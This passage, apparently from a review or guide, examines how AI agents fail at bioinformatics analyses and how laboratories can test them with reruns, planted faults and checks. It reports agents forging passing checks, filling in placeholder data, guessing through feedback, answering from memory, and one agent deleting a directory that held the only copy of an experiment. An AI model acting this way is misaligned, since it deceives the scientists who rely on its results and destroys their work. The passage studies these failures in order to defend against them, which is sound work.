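Every combination lost between 0.06 and 0.12 from the first subtask to the second, and scores on later subtasks nearly always stayed below the first. Scores were also lower on subtasks that built on earlier answers than on those that did not. Compounding errors could explain these results, but the later subtasks may also be harder in themselves. Working out which regulatory proteins have changed, for example, is harder than listing genes, regardless of the earlier answers. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving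 some agents the correct earlier answers and measuring how much their later scores improve.

Subtasks also depend on each other less than the simple model assumes. In the kidney task, the question about the four genes names them, so an agent can answer it correctly even if its first list was wrong. A laboratory can do the same by restating important facts in each request instead of relying on the agent to carry them forward.

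The three runs of a task usually received similar scores, which suggests that agents fail more through consistent errors than by chance, although two runs with the same score can contain different errors. For example, an agent that returns 50 genes when the scientist wanted 10 will probably do so again if the task is rerun.

### How long analyses go wrong

Shaked and Nagisetty identified these habits by having Claude Opus 5 describe how each failed attempt in a sample of subtasks departed from the expected answer, then using software to group similar descriptions. This produced 12 kinds of failure, covering 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the others were too unusual to form a group. The researchers did not compare Claude's judgements with human reviewers'. The percentages below are shares of the grouped failures, and the ranges exclude Grok 4.3, which behaved differently from the other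 models.

Returning too much was the most common problem, at 37–55%. Suppose a researcher asks for the few genes that best mark the patients' antiviral response, and the reference answer has 10. An agent that returns 50 genes, including all 10, has a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 0.33. Some of these failures may reflect vague requests, since "the few genes" could reasonably mean 5 or 25.

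In 22–34% of cases, the agent replaced the stated criterion with its own. For example, the researcher might ask for every gene with an adjusted p-value below 0.05, and the agent might also require a doubling in expression, which would remove genes with smaller but reliable changes. The problem is more serious when the agent tests only candidate genes that it chose itself. If it tests only 50 well-known antiviral genes, any differences it finds will point to an antiviral response.

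Changing the procedure accounted for 10–16%. For example, agents used unadjusted p-values where the task required adjusted ones, and so reported several times more genes than they should have. The output file looks the same either way, so a reader has to check which column the agent filtered on.

Agents also used prior knowledge instead of the data in 3–15% of cases. Some added well-known genes to a list they had computed, and others wrote the answer without opening the data. In the blood study, an agent could name the textbook antiviral genes *ISG15*, *IFIT1* and *MX1*, and the answer would look convincing whether or not those genes differed in these patients. Writing the answer from memory made up half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures, but at most 7% of any other combination's.

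The remaining 4–12% came from agents returning too little. They filtered two data sets strictly before looking for shared genes, and almost none were left.

BixBench3 provides more evidence of failures that stop an analysis altogether. A language model reviewed each run and marked which of ten failure types it showed. Retry loops, in which the agent repeats nearly the same failing command without working out why it fails, were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and stopping too early was twice as common. Of the 65 best runs, only one stopped too early and none got stuck in a loop. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) describes a case in which several agents used large numbers of tokens but still gave up before their workflow had run successfully.

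Placeholder output is harder to spot because the required file exists. If alignment fails for one of the blood samples, an agent might fill that person's column with the average of the other samples and continue. The table is then complete, so every later program accepts it. Rahman and colleagues found that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check would expose them.

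### Objective drift

Over a long run, an agent may gradually start to pursue something other than the original request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Each action was related to finding Turner, but none brought the agent closer to the software.

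In a data analysis, fixing an immediate problem can replace the original goal in the same way. Suppose the blood study's statistical program fails because two participants have no recorded age. The agent now aims to make the program run, so it removes the correction for age. A person would probably have looked up the missing ages.

Context loss can make drift worse. Many harnesses summarise the earlier part of a long session, and OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why a fix failed. Without that reason in its context, an agent may retry a method it had already rejected. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in its coding harness, Codex, in which the agent keeps notes and can search earlier parts of the session.

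Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks, using Claude to annotate them. The error that led to the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This is mildly encouraging, since a reviewer could have caught many of the errors from the record. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the rules, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

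Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This matters to biologists because safety filters sometimes block legitimate biological requests. A harness should report such a run as interrupted and return no answer.

### When feedback rewards guessing

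In OmicsBench, feedback raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13. The feedback message stated only that the answer was below the required threshold and that the agent should review its approach, without identifying the faulty step. Most of the improvement came with the first retry.

Part of the gain may come from guessing. On a question with four options, an agent that guesses at random is right 25% of the time on the first attempt. If it learns after each attempt whether it was right and never repeats an option, it will find the answer within three attempts 75% of the time without doing any analysis. Shaked and Nagisetty saw agents do this, so they left multiple-choice subtasks out of their detailed results on retries. An agent can do something similar with a gene list by loosening the threshold until the list passes. The researchers therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on how much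 feedback improves the analysis itself. They suggest a comparison with retries that receive no feedback, which would show how much of the gain comes from having more attempts.

In a laboratory, where there is no answer key, a scientist's reactions can serve as one. If the head of the blood study rejects two pathway tables, saying they look wrong, and accepts a third that shows an antiviral response, the agent has been searching for the result the scientist expected. The scientist may then mistake the third table for independent support.

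Feedback is safer when it identifies a problem in the work without revealing the preferred result. For example, the group can ask the agent to find out why sample 7 has half as many reads as the others, but saying "I expected more immune genes" would show the agent what result to produce. The group should also limit the number of attempts and log all of them.

### Checks between the steps

The most direct defence is to test each file before the next step uses it. For the blood study, with two treated patients left out, the tests might be:

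| File | Test | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Table of counts | The 18 column names match the approved list of participants | A patient who should have been left out |
| Table of counts | Genes on the Y chromosome are active only in samples from men | Swapped labels between a man and a woman |
| Table of counts | No column is a copy or an average of others | Placeholder data |
| Table of differing genes | For three genes, the direction of change matches the counts | Patients and controls the wrong way round |
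| Enriched pathways | The background contains only genes that the program tested | An unsuitable background |
| Written conclusion | Every pathway named is in the table and passes the cut-off | A claim from memory |

Most of these tests need only a few lines of code. Someone should write them before the run and keep them where the agent can't edit them, because Rahman and colleagues found agents that had forged a passing check. A failed test should stop the run. If the tests catch 60% of errors and someone repairs each one, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 2%, and the chance of completing ten steps with no remaining errors rises from 60% to 82%.

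A second language model can look for errors that simple tests miss, but it is not very reliable. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. On BixBench, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 63% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 39%. On the longer programming runs, the best model did so in 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 never flagged a sound BixBench run as faulty, but it missed 42% of the failed ones. The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, to judge runs. Using Scout to choose among 16 attempts at each BixBench task raised the success rate only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

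Restating the question takes little effort and helps protect against drift. The group can keep the request in a short file that lists the participants, the comparison, the criterion and the form of the answer, and the harness can add it to the model's input at the start of every stage. Before starting, the agent states which samples and cut-off it will use, and a script checks them against the file. Wang and colleagues concluded that fixing the terms of a task at the start could have addressed many of the failures they studied, though they based this on the records and did not test it on working agents.

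Both kinds of check are easier when the group delegates the work in smaller parts. The blood study divides into producing the counts, finding the differing genes, and interpreting the pathways. The group can start a new session for each part and supply only the request and the files that have passed their tests. This keeps failed attempts and abandoned ideas out of the model's input and gives a reviewer a shorter record to read. But it takes more of the scientist's time, and useful details can get lost between sessions. Dividing the work is also not enough by itself, since agents in OmicsBench received one subtask at a time and still failed most of them.

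For large data sets, it may be best to leave the heaviest step, aligning and counting the reads, to a conventional pipeline and have the agent start from the table of counts. If the agent has to process the raw data, it should first run everything on two samples with a small fraction of their reads. This exposes missing software and wrong file paths within minutes and gives an estimate of the time and disk space the full run will need. Disk space needs particular care. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the benchmark marked the task as solved even though the agent had run out of space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

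## Rerunning the analysis and testing it with faulty inputs

An analysis can pass every check between its steps and still give a different result when it is rerun. Run-to-run stability is how closely repeated runs of the same agent on the same task agree. If five runs of the blood study all point to an antiviral response, the result probably doesn't depend on one chance decision. It could still be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake in every run. To find out how an agent handles mistakes in its data, the group has to give it data with a known fault.

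### Why two runs differ

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent can make a different choice at any step when it repeats an analysis. Most differences, such as a new file name, are harmless. But if the agent is about equally likely to choose either of two statistical programs, the second run may analyse the data with a different program from the first.

The tools' results can also vary between runs. Programs that sort single cells into groups often use random numbers and can return slightly different groups each time unless the agent fixes the random seed. A database server may time out during only one run, and the agent may then use another source.

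Other differences come from choices that a competent analyst could make either way. Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent Bench*, compared the logs of four runs in which GPT-5.2 used the program Salmon to count RNA molecules in simulated data. All four followed the same correct outline. Two used the basic settings, one kept duplicate sequences when it built the index, and one switched on corrections for bias in the reads. The final counts still had a correlation of 1.000, so the choices made almost no difference here. Real reads may contain more of this bias, in which case correcting for it could matter.

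Human researchers disagree in similar ways. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works better for some patients than for others. A 2011 study linked patients' response to the drug to a genetic variant. A year later, a trial in people with pre-diabetes found that the variant had no effect, and an analysis that pooled five groups of patients found a real but smaller effect. If an agent's runs differ because they made different defensible choices, more runs will not settle which choice is better, so someone who knows the data has to decide.

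### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists overlap. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

Suppose two runs of the blood study each report 100 genes, and 60 appear on both lists. Each list has 40 genes of its own, so there are 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 different genes, and the index is 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. Two random lists of 100 from 20,000 genes would share half a gene on average and score about 0.003. A score of 0.43 is far above chance, but 40% of each list is missing from the other.

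The index also falls when the lists differ in length. If one run reports 400 genes and another, which also requires expression to double, reports 150 of the same genes, the index is 150 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.38, although the runs do not contradict each other. The index also ignores the direction of change, so two runs with identical lists score 1 even if one of them swapped patients and controls.

The usual measure for comparing numbers is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. Calculating it for the log₂ fold changes from the two runs would reveal the swap, because every increase in one run would be a decrease in the other.

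### BioAgent Bench: finished analyses that disagree

BioAgent Bench has ten tasks, including finding the genes that differ between two growth forms of a yeast and identifying the viruses in a sample from a sick dolphin. Each task must run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, so most of the data sets are small. The agent gets the files, a short request and a required format for the answer.

Most leading models finished nearly all the steps. In the Codex harness, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100%, Gemini 3 Pro 97%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.5% each. GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model, completed 82.5%. The choice of harness greatly affected some models' completion rates. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 68% in another harness, OpenCode, while the open-weight model MiniMax M2.1 completed 12.5% in Codex and 74% in OpenCode.

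Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the runs. It was given the names of the agent's folders and files, the final table and the reference answer. Its instructions put completion ahead of correct results, so a step that produced a table of counts with wrong numbers could still be marked as finished. Fa and colleagues acknowledge that such a grader can reward work that merely looks plausible. They also found that models that produced better plans completed more steps (a correlation of 0.61), whereas Liu and colleagues found no significant link between the quality of a plan and the quality of the finished task. The findings may differ partly because Fa and colleagues measured completion and used the same model to grade both the plans and the runs.

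To measure stability, Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on each task except one, which needed too much computing. They then tested it on corrupted data, on data with an irrelevant "decoy" file added, and with a padded prompt. The results for each task were:

| Task | Jaccard | Correlation | Noticed corruption | Ignored decoy | Change in completion with padded prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
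| Pathways in mouse models of Alzheimer's disease | 0.160 | 0.219 | No | Yes | −12.5 |
| Gene clusters in four bacterial genomes | 0.004 | – | No | No | −20 |
| Variant that causes cystic fibrosis | 1.000 | – | No | Yes | 0 |
| Differing genes in a yeast | 0.978 | 0.995 | Yes | Yes | −100 |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.000 | – | Yes | Yes | +75 |
| Variants in a human reference sample | – | – | Yes | Yes | −20 |
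| Bacteria in two environmental samples | 0.395 | 0.746 | Yes | No | −100 |
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | 0.114 | 0.395 | Yes | Yes | −100 |
| RNA counts in simulated data | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Viruses in a dolphin sample | 0.667 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Fa and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.43 and a mean correlation of 0.73. But the nine Jaccard values average 0.48, and the mean is 0.43 only if the task without repeat runs counts as zero. Few tasks scored near either Jaccard average, as three were almost perfectly stable and four scored below 0.2.

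Some of these scores exaggerate the agreement or the disagreement. In the simulated task, the list of RNA molecules comes from the reference file, so any working run returns the same list. In the gene-cluster task, the comparison used text labels, so two runs that described the same function in different words would have counted as disagreeing. The correlation covers only items that all the runs reported, so it leaves out disagreements about which items belong on the list. But these problems don't obviously explain the disagreement in the muscle task. A biologist who read only one of its four reports could not have known that the runs mostly listed different genes for the various cell types, or that even for the shared genes the numbers correlated at only 0.395.

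### Corrupted files, decoys and padded prompts

The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks. In six of those seven, Fa and colleagues had replaced about 90% of the letters in some or all of the read files with N, which stands for an unreadable letter, and set every quality score to the minimum. In the seventh, the muscle task, they had changed every recorded value to 777.

The three faults the agent missed were in files that still looked usable. One was a results table with constant, uninformative values, and another was a set of genomes with 1,600 extra letters. The third was in the cystic fibrosis task, where the sample information had been scrambled and no longer matched the request. The agent carried on and gave a wrong answer. With clean data, all four runs of that task had found the same variant, so perfect stability across runs did not mean that the agent checked its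 inputs.

In four of the seven tasks, the agent flagged the corruption but continued, for example by trying another analysis or downloading a replacement reference. A reader who sees only the final table might miss the warning.

The decoys misled the agent in two tasks. In the gene-cluster task, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, including the genome of an unrelated bacterium. In the other, it used a database of viruses to identify bacteria. In the blood study, an agent that loads every file in a folder could likewise pick up a sample from someone else's project.

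To make the padded prompts, Fa and colleagues put 808 to 1,877 words of background on the topic before the request. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. In three tasks it fell from 100% to zero, as the agent kept restating the request and then stopped without producing anything useful. However, completion of the *E. coli* task rose by 75 points. The run without padding, which apparently completed only a quarter of the steps, had probably gone badly by chance, since irrelevant text is unlikely to have helped that much. A bad run could equally explain one of the falls.

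All of these tests ran each task once and used GPT-5.2, which several newer models have since overtaken. With seven successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 40% to 89%. The AI grader affects only the completion rates, including those with padded prompts. The researchers judged the corruption and decoy tests by reading the logs themselves and calculated the stability scores with formulas. The pattern in the missed faults is probably the most useful result, since a real laboratory is more likely to have two swapped labels than a file that is 90% unreadable.

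### BioMysteryBench: right answers the agent can't repeat

It is easier to see whether a success was luck when a question has a single answer than when the output is a long list, which can differ in many small ways. For BioMysteryBench, experts took real data sets, removed the identifying information and asked the agent to recover it. The agent might have to work out which gene researchers had switched off, or which virus had infected a patient. The answers come from the experiment itself or from an independent test, so they don't depend on another analyst's interpretation.

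Up to five experts attempted each question. Of the 99 questions, 76 were solved by at least one expert and 23 by none. Each model tried every question five times. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.4% of its attempts on the 76 questions and 23.5% of its attempts on the other 23.

The repeats show that the successes on the harder set were also less dependable:

| Model and question set | Solved in at least 4 of 5 attempts | Solved in only 1 or 2 |
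|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, solved by experts | 86% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, not solved by experts | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved by experts | 75% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not solved by experts | 22% | 56% |

These are shares of the questions that the model solved at least once. Getting one right answer in five attempts is fairly easy, since an agent with a 20% chance on each attempt would do so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A headline about AI solving problems that defeated experts may therefore be based partly on answers that the model would not repeat in the next run.

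The drop is based on few questions. The published percentages fit only if Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 at least once, so 44% is four of those nine. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged that it held up. Anthropic also wrote the benchmark and had its own models to sell, though objective answers leave less room for favouritism than a marking scheme would.

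Newer models do much better. After outside feedback, Anthropic removed nine questions, six of them from the harder set. It then reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.1% on the questions experts had solved and 49.4% on the harder set, which they had not. In a later test with tighter limits on network access, Anthropic reported 91.4% and 51.8% for the same model. The two scores on the harder set match 42 and 44 correct answers, each out of 85 attempts.

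Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranks models on both sets together. On 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.11%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63% and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 with 79.26% each. The list did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra. Each score is the average of three runs of the 90-question benchmark, or 270 attempts, so first and second place are four correct answers apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2.95 per question and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.37, so a laboratory could run GPT-6.1 Sol about eight times for the price of running Claude Sonnet 5.5 once.

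The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether to trust a run. Vals AI had a language model read the final message of each failed attempt and found that most confidently gave a wrong answer. OpenAI's models expressed uncertainty or ended without a definite answer more often than the other models.

### Why scores can be stable when answers are not

In OmicsBench, three runs of a task usually received similar scores even though the average overlap between their answers was 0.43. This is partly because different answers can earn the same score. For example, if the reference answer has ten genes, one run might return the first five plus five wrong genes, and another might return the last five plus five other wrong genes. Both have a precision and a recall of 50%, so both have an F1 score of 0.5, but the two lists have no gene in common. Assessing stability therefore requires comparing the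 answers with each other as well as with the reference.

The benchmarks also set different tasks. OmicsBench divides a study into subtasks with fairly specific questions and tests a dozen models. BioAgent Bench measured stability only for GPT-5.2 and typically described a whole analysis in a sentence or two, which left more choices to the agent. An agent should vary less between runs when the request specifies more of the method. Fa and colleagues expect fixed software versions, templates for settings and reference data chosen in advance to reduce variation too, but they did not test this.

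### What a majority vote can do

If runs differ, an obvious remedy is to take the most common answer. Consider a question with two possible answers, such as whether a pathway is more active in patients or in controls. Let p be the chance that one run is right, and suppose that the runs are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%. For p = 0.4 it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so accuracy falls from 40% to about 35%. Voting favours the answer the agent tends to give, so adding runs makes the result worse on hard questions, where the agent is wrong more often than right.

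Unreliable answers are easier to spot when a question has many possible answers. If the agent has to name the gene that researchers switched off, for example, wrong runs may name different genes, leaving the vote without a majority. The reader then at least knows that the answer is uncertain.

The larger problem is that runs of the same agent are not independent, because they share a model, a prompt and files. If something in the data misleads every run in the same way on 10% of questions, and each run is right 8 times in 9 on the rest, a single run is still right 80% of the time. But a vote of three is right only 87% of the time, and adding more runs cannot raise that above 90%. Agreement is also weaker evidence, since three matching answers are right 86% of the time with this shared error, compared with 98% for independent runs that are each right 80% of the time.

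Real agents may share even more of their errors. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 108 tasks involving office software, web research and data analysis, and the average success rate was 80.6%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, all three runs would have succeeded on 52% of tasks. Instead, all three succeeded on 73% and all three failed on 13%. These figures imply that at least two runs succeeded on 88 tasks, or 81.5%. A majority vote would therefore have raised the success rate by about one percentage point, compared with nearly ten if the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent. These tasks were not biological, but BioMysteryBench shows a similar split on the questions that experts solved, where models tended to succeed every time or never. In the first tests on BixBench, a majority vote over ten runs did not improve results.

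Repeating the analysis with a model from another company may remove some shared errors, but not those that come from the data or from a vague request. Voting on a list of genes can also mix results from different methods. If a group keeps every gene that appears in two of three runs, and only one run corrected for age, the combined list does not match any single analysis that somebody could describe or defend.

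### A test plan for the blood study

Reruns are more useful for finding where results disagree than for settling disagreements by majority vote. The group can run the whole analysis five times, each time in a new session without access to the earlier results. The model version, harness and settings should stay the same. Even refusals can depend on the harness. The benchmark developer LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused more tasks in a harness called Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark it tried, and on one of them the refusal rate in Pi was 49.3%.

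The group then compares the files in order. If the five tables of counts match but the lists of differing genes have a Jaccard index of 0.4, the runs diverged in the statistics, and the group should be able to find where in the logs. Perhaps three runs corrected for age and two did not. A statistician decides whether the correction is right for this study, the group writes that decision into the request, and the agent reruns the analysis. If both versions are defensible and only one shows an antiviral response, the group should report both results.

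Five matching runs are reassuring but not conclusive. An agent that reaches a different conclusion one time in five would still reach the same conclusion in all five runs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Next, the group plants faults in copies of the data. Obvious faults check that the agent looks at its inputs at all, but most should be the kind that lets every program run normally:

| Planted fault | Response to look for |
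|---|---|
| Most letters in one person's reads replaced with N | Stops and names the sample |
| One person's counts all set to the same number | Stops before the statistics |
| Samples from a man and a woman swapped | Reports that Y-chromosome genes do not fit the recorded sex |
| An annotation for an older genome build placed beside the right one | Uses the matching file and records the choice |
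| Reads from a mouse added to the folder | Leaves them out and mentions them |
| Four pages of background placed before the request | Reaches the same result as without them |

For each fault, the group should record separately whether the agent noticed it, whether it acted correctly and whether the final report mentions it. GPT-5.2 would have scored well on noticing but badly on stopping. The set should also include some untouched copies, because otherwise an agent that flags every data set would appear perfect.

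Testing an agent on a handful of faults cannot show that it is highly reliable. An agent that misses one fault in ten has a 35% chance of catching all the faults in a set of ten, but only a 4% chance in a set of thirty. The group can build up to thirty gradually by adding a few new faults whenever it changes the model or the harness. Faults in the table of counts are the quickest to test, because the agent can skip the alignment.

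Negative controls are data in which there is nothing to find. The group can relabel the twenty people so that the "patients" and the "controls" each include five real patients and five real controls, and then give the agent the usual request. There are more than 30,000 ways to do this. Any difference between the "patients" and the "controls" is then due to chance, and with the usual adjustment most of these data sets should yield no differing genes. The agent should report that plainly. If it loosens the cut-off until some genes appear, or describes an antiviral response among the mislabelled patients, the group has reason to doubt the same claim in the real report.

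Another control tests whether the agent relies on well-known gene names. A script replaces every name in the real table of counts with a code, such as G00417, and the agent produces its list of differing genes without knowing their names. The script then translates the codes back. The statistics don't depend on the names, so the list should match the one from the ordinary run almost exactly. If *ISG15* and *IFIT1* appear only when the agent can read their names, the agent did not find them in the data from the patients' blood.

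## Judging whether a finding is biologically sound

An agent can give the same answer in every run, catch every planted fault and still draw a conclusion that the biology does not support. In the blood study, the conclusion is that the patients' blood cells show a raised antiviral response. Support for it can come at four levels, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next:

| Level of support | Question for the blood study | Example of a failure |
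|---|---|---|
| The code ran | Did every program finish and produce a usable file? | The table of differing genes stops halfway |
| The statistics fit the design | Can this comparison, with these people, answer the question? | One sequencing run held all the patients and another all the controls |
| The interpretation is plausible | Does the explanation fit the rest of the data and established biology? | Half of the main antiviral genes went down |
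| An independent experiment agrees | Does new evidence from outside the analysis point the same way? | The genes do not differ in a new group of patients |

Ang and colleagues propose a similar series of checks, but split the statistical level into one check on the study's design and one on the inference. They warn against calling all of these "validation", because readers may mistake a successful software test for biological evidence. An agent that fails a check can continue working, but has to weaken its claim. Without outside confirmation, for example, it could report an association in the twenty people studied, but not a marker that doctors can use. Ang and colleagues call this calibrated abstention, and found that published systems rarely describe explicit rules for it.

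One paragraph of an agent's report may contain claims that need very different evidence. For example, an agent analysing a blood study might write that antiviral genes are more active in the patients, that this activity is linked to the disease, that a virus causes the disease, and that an antiviral drug could help. The study can support at most the first two claims, so a reviewer has to judge each claim separately.

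### Counting cells as if they were people

Suppose the group follows up the blood study with single-cell sequencing of three patients and three controls, 1,000 cells from each. The agent compares the 3,000 patient cells with the 3,000 control cells and finds thousands of genes that differ between the two groups. Every program has run correctly, but the agent has treated each cell as an independent piece of evidence.

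Cells from one person share that person's genes, age, recent infections and sample handling, so they resemble each other more than they resemble cells from someone else. A biological replicate is an independent unit, which here is the donor. Counting cells as replicates is called pseudoreplication.

The size of the error depends on the correlation r between two cells from the same donor. If a gene's activity varies across all cells with variance σ², a share r of that variance lies between donors and the rest lies between cells of the same donor. The average over m cells from one donor then has the variance

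rσ² + (1 − r)σ² ÷ m = (σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the m cells from a donor were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ² ÷ m. A correlation of r between the cells multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. With 1,000 cells per donor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 3,000 cells in each group carry about as much information as 3,000 ÷ 100.9 ≈ 30 independent cells.

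The agent's standard errors are too small by a factor of √100.9, or about ten. For a gene that does not differ between patients and controls, a test at the usual 5% level would give a false positive about 85% of the time. Adjusting for the number of genes does not solve this, because the p-values being adjusted are already wrong.

More cells per donor would hardly help. With 10,000 cells per donor, each group would still be equivalent to about 30 independent cells. Ten donors per group with 100 cells each would be equivalent to about 92, using a third as many cells as the original plan. The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, since it varies between genes and cell types, but even at 0.01 the 3,000 cells would be equivalent to only about 270.

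The usual remedy is to add up each gene's counts across all of a donor's cells of the same type, then compare the three totals from one group with the three from the other. A statistical model that includes the donor as a variable can also work. Both methods estimate the variation between people from very few people, so a small study will often find nothing.

A reader can often tell that an agent has treated cells, rather than donors, as independent samples by comparing the p-values with the number of donors. There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so a test that relies solely on reshuffling people between the groups can't give a two-sided p-value below 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. Other tests can give lower p-values because they make assumptions about how the values vary, but a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰ from six people almost certainly means the agent counted cells.

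Ang and colleagues describe an invented case in which an agent looks for an immune-cell state associated with a disease. The commands all succeed, the plots look plausible and an inflammatory pathway is enriched. However, the agent counted cells as replicates, and the patients' samples came from one sequencing batch and the controls' from another. The batch problem is worse because, although a reanalysis could correct the counting, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from that of the batch in those data. The agent should report that it can't tell from this comparison whether the cell state is associated with the disease.

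### Circular labels and causal claims

Single-cell analysis also involves labelling cells. Software groups cells with similar gene activity, and the agent labels each group using genes that mark known cell types. Suppose it labels a group "activated T cells" because the gene *CD69* is active, and later cites *CD69* activity to confirm the label. This adds no support for the label, because the agent has used the same evidence twice.

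A statistical test can be circular in the same way. If software splits cells into two groups by their gene activity and then tests which genes differ between the groups, some genes will differ strongly even if all the cells are of one type. This is like sorting people into tall and short groups and then testing whether the groups differ in height. A tiny p-value from such a test doesn't show that the groups are distinct cell types.

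Checking a cell-type label against evidence that was not used to assign it avoids circular reasoning. Researchers can leave some known markers out of the labelling and check them afterwards, or measure proteins on the cells' surface. The agent should also look for markers that the labelled cell type should not have. A group of cells with markers of both T cells and B cells may consist of doublets, which are pairs of cells that the machine captured together and recorded as one.

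Benchmark scores for labelling can have a related flaw. In *AI for Biologists*, a review of biological models and agents, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out that curated databases have shaped both the training of language models and the reference answers used to test them on gene function. The models do worse on poorly studied genes and unusual species, where a laboratory would most like help.

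An agent can also draw an unsound causal claim from a sound association. The original blood study measured each person's blood cells together, so a gene's average activity depends on the mix of cells as well as on its activity in each cell. Suppose an antiviral gene has an activity of 10 in monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and 1 in all other cells. If monocytes make up 15% of the controls' cells, the average is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.35. If they make up 30% of the patients' cells, it is 3.7. The gene appears 57% more active in the patients, even though its activity in each type of cell is the same in both groups.

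Even if the cells themselves have changed, the antiviral response may be a result of the disease, a drug or a recent cold. Other papers that link the same genes to the same disease don't establish the cause if they also report only associations. To test for a cause, someone has to change the suspected cause and see what happens, for instance by blocking the antiviral signal in cultured cells.

### What language models lack for raw sequences

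Biological grounding is especially hard when the evidence is a raw sequence. A language model learns from text, so it can describe a gene in some detail from its name if many papers discuss it. But if a patient has a single changed letter in a stretch of DNA that nobody has written about, the model has no text to draw on. Cai and colleagues add that training a model to reason for longer doesn't supply the missing information.

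A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, for example to predict protein structure. Many such tools learn by predicting a protein's hidden amino acids from the rest, while training software adjusts the model to reduce its errors. After training on millions of proteins, the model has learned patterns that no one labelled, such as which amino acids tend to change together because they touch in the folded protein.

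The trained model can then score a mutation by how much less plausible it makes the sequence. If the model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 0.6 and the mutant one 0.006, the score is ln(0.006 ÷ 0.6) ≈ −4.6. A strongly negative score suggests that such a change has rarely survived evolution, so the mutation is more likely to damage the protein.

A language model can use such a tool in two main ways. It can call the tool like any other program and read the score. Alternatively, developers can feed the tool's embedding of the sequence (a list of numbers, like those used in text retrieval) directly into the language model and train the model to use them. BioReason, a system for reasoning about DNA, uses the second method.

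According to Cai and colleagues, the language model in BioReason classified variants as harmful or harmless with 49% accuracy on its own, which is no better than chance if half of the variants were harmful. Accuracy rose to 80% with embeddings from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from many species, but only to 61% with embeddings from another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer. On another task, the system had to name the disease that a variant causes, given a written description of the gene and its pathway. The language model alone reached 90% accuracy, and adding embeddings made little difference.

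### Checking whether a model used its data

Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) examined the disease task more closely in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* They used versions of BioReason trained by other researchers because the developers had not released the original. When they shuffled the letters of the DNA, BioReason's accuracy stayed at 84.7%, although 7% of its answers changed. They then paired the DNA from one case with the written description from another. In 97.9% of these mismatched pairs, BioReason gave the disease that matched the text.

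Ignoring the DNA did little harm here. On the 165 questions for which the text did not always determine the answer, a simple classifier using Evo 2's embeddings scored 73.6%, against 70.8% for one using only text. The results don't contradict the jump from 49% to 80%, because Fang and colleagues did not test that task. But they show that a model given a sequence can answer correctly while making almost no use of it.

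Two models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they had used to reach their answers. BioReason's explanations begin by naming the DNA letter that changed. One version stated on all 145 test questions that a T had become a C, and gave the same answer after the researchers shuffled the DNA. The substitution it named was correct in 7% of cases. Another model, C2S-Scale, labels cell types from a ranked list of a cell's active genes. When Fang and colleagues asked it to justify its labels, 63% to 85% of the genes it cited, depending on the data set, were for ribosomes, the protein-making machinery found in nearly every cell. Asking for a justification also lowered its accuracy from 45% to 41%.

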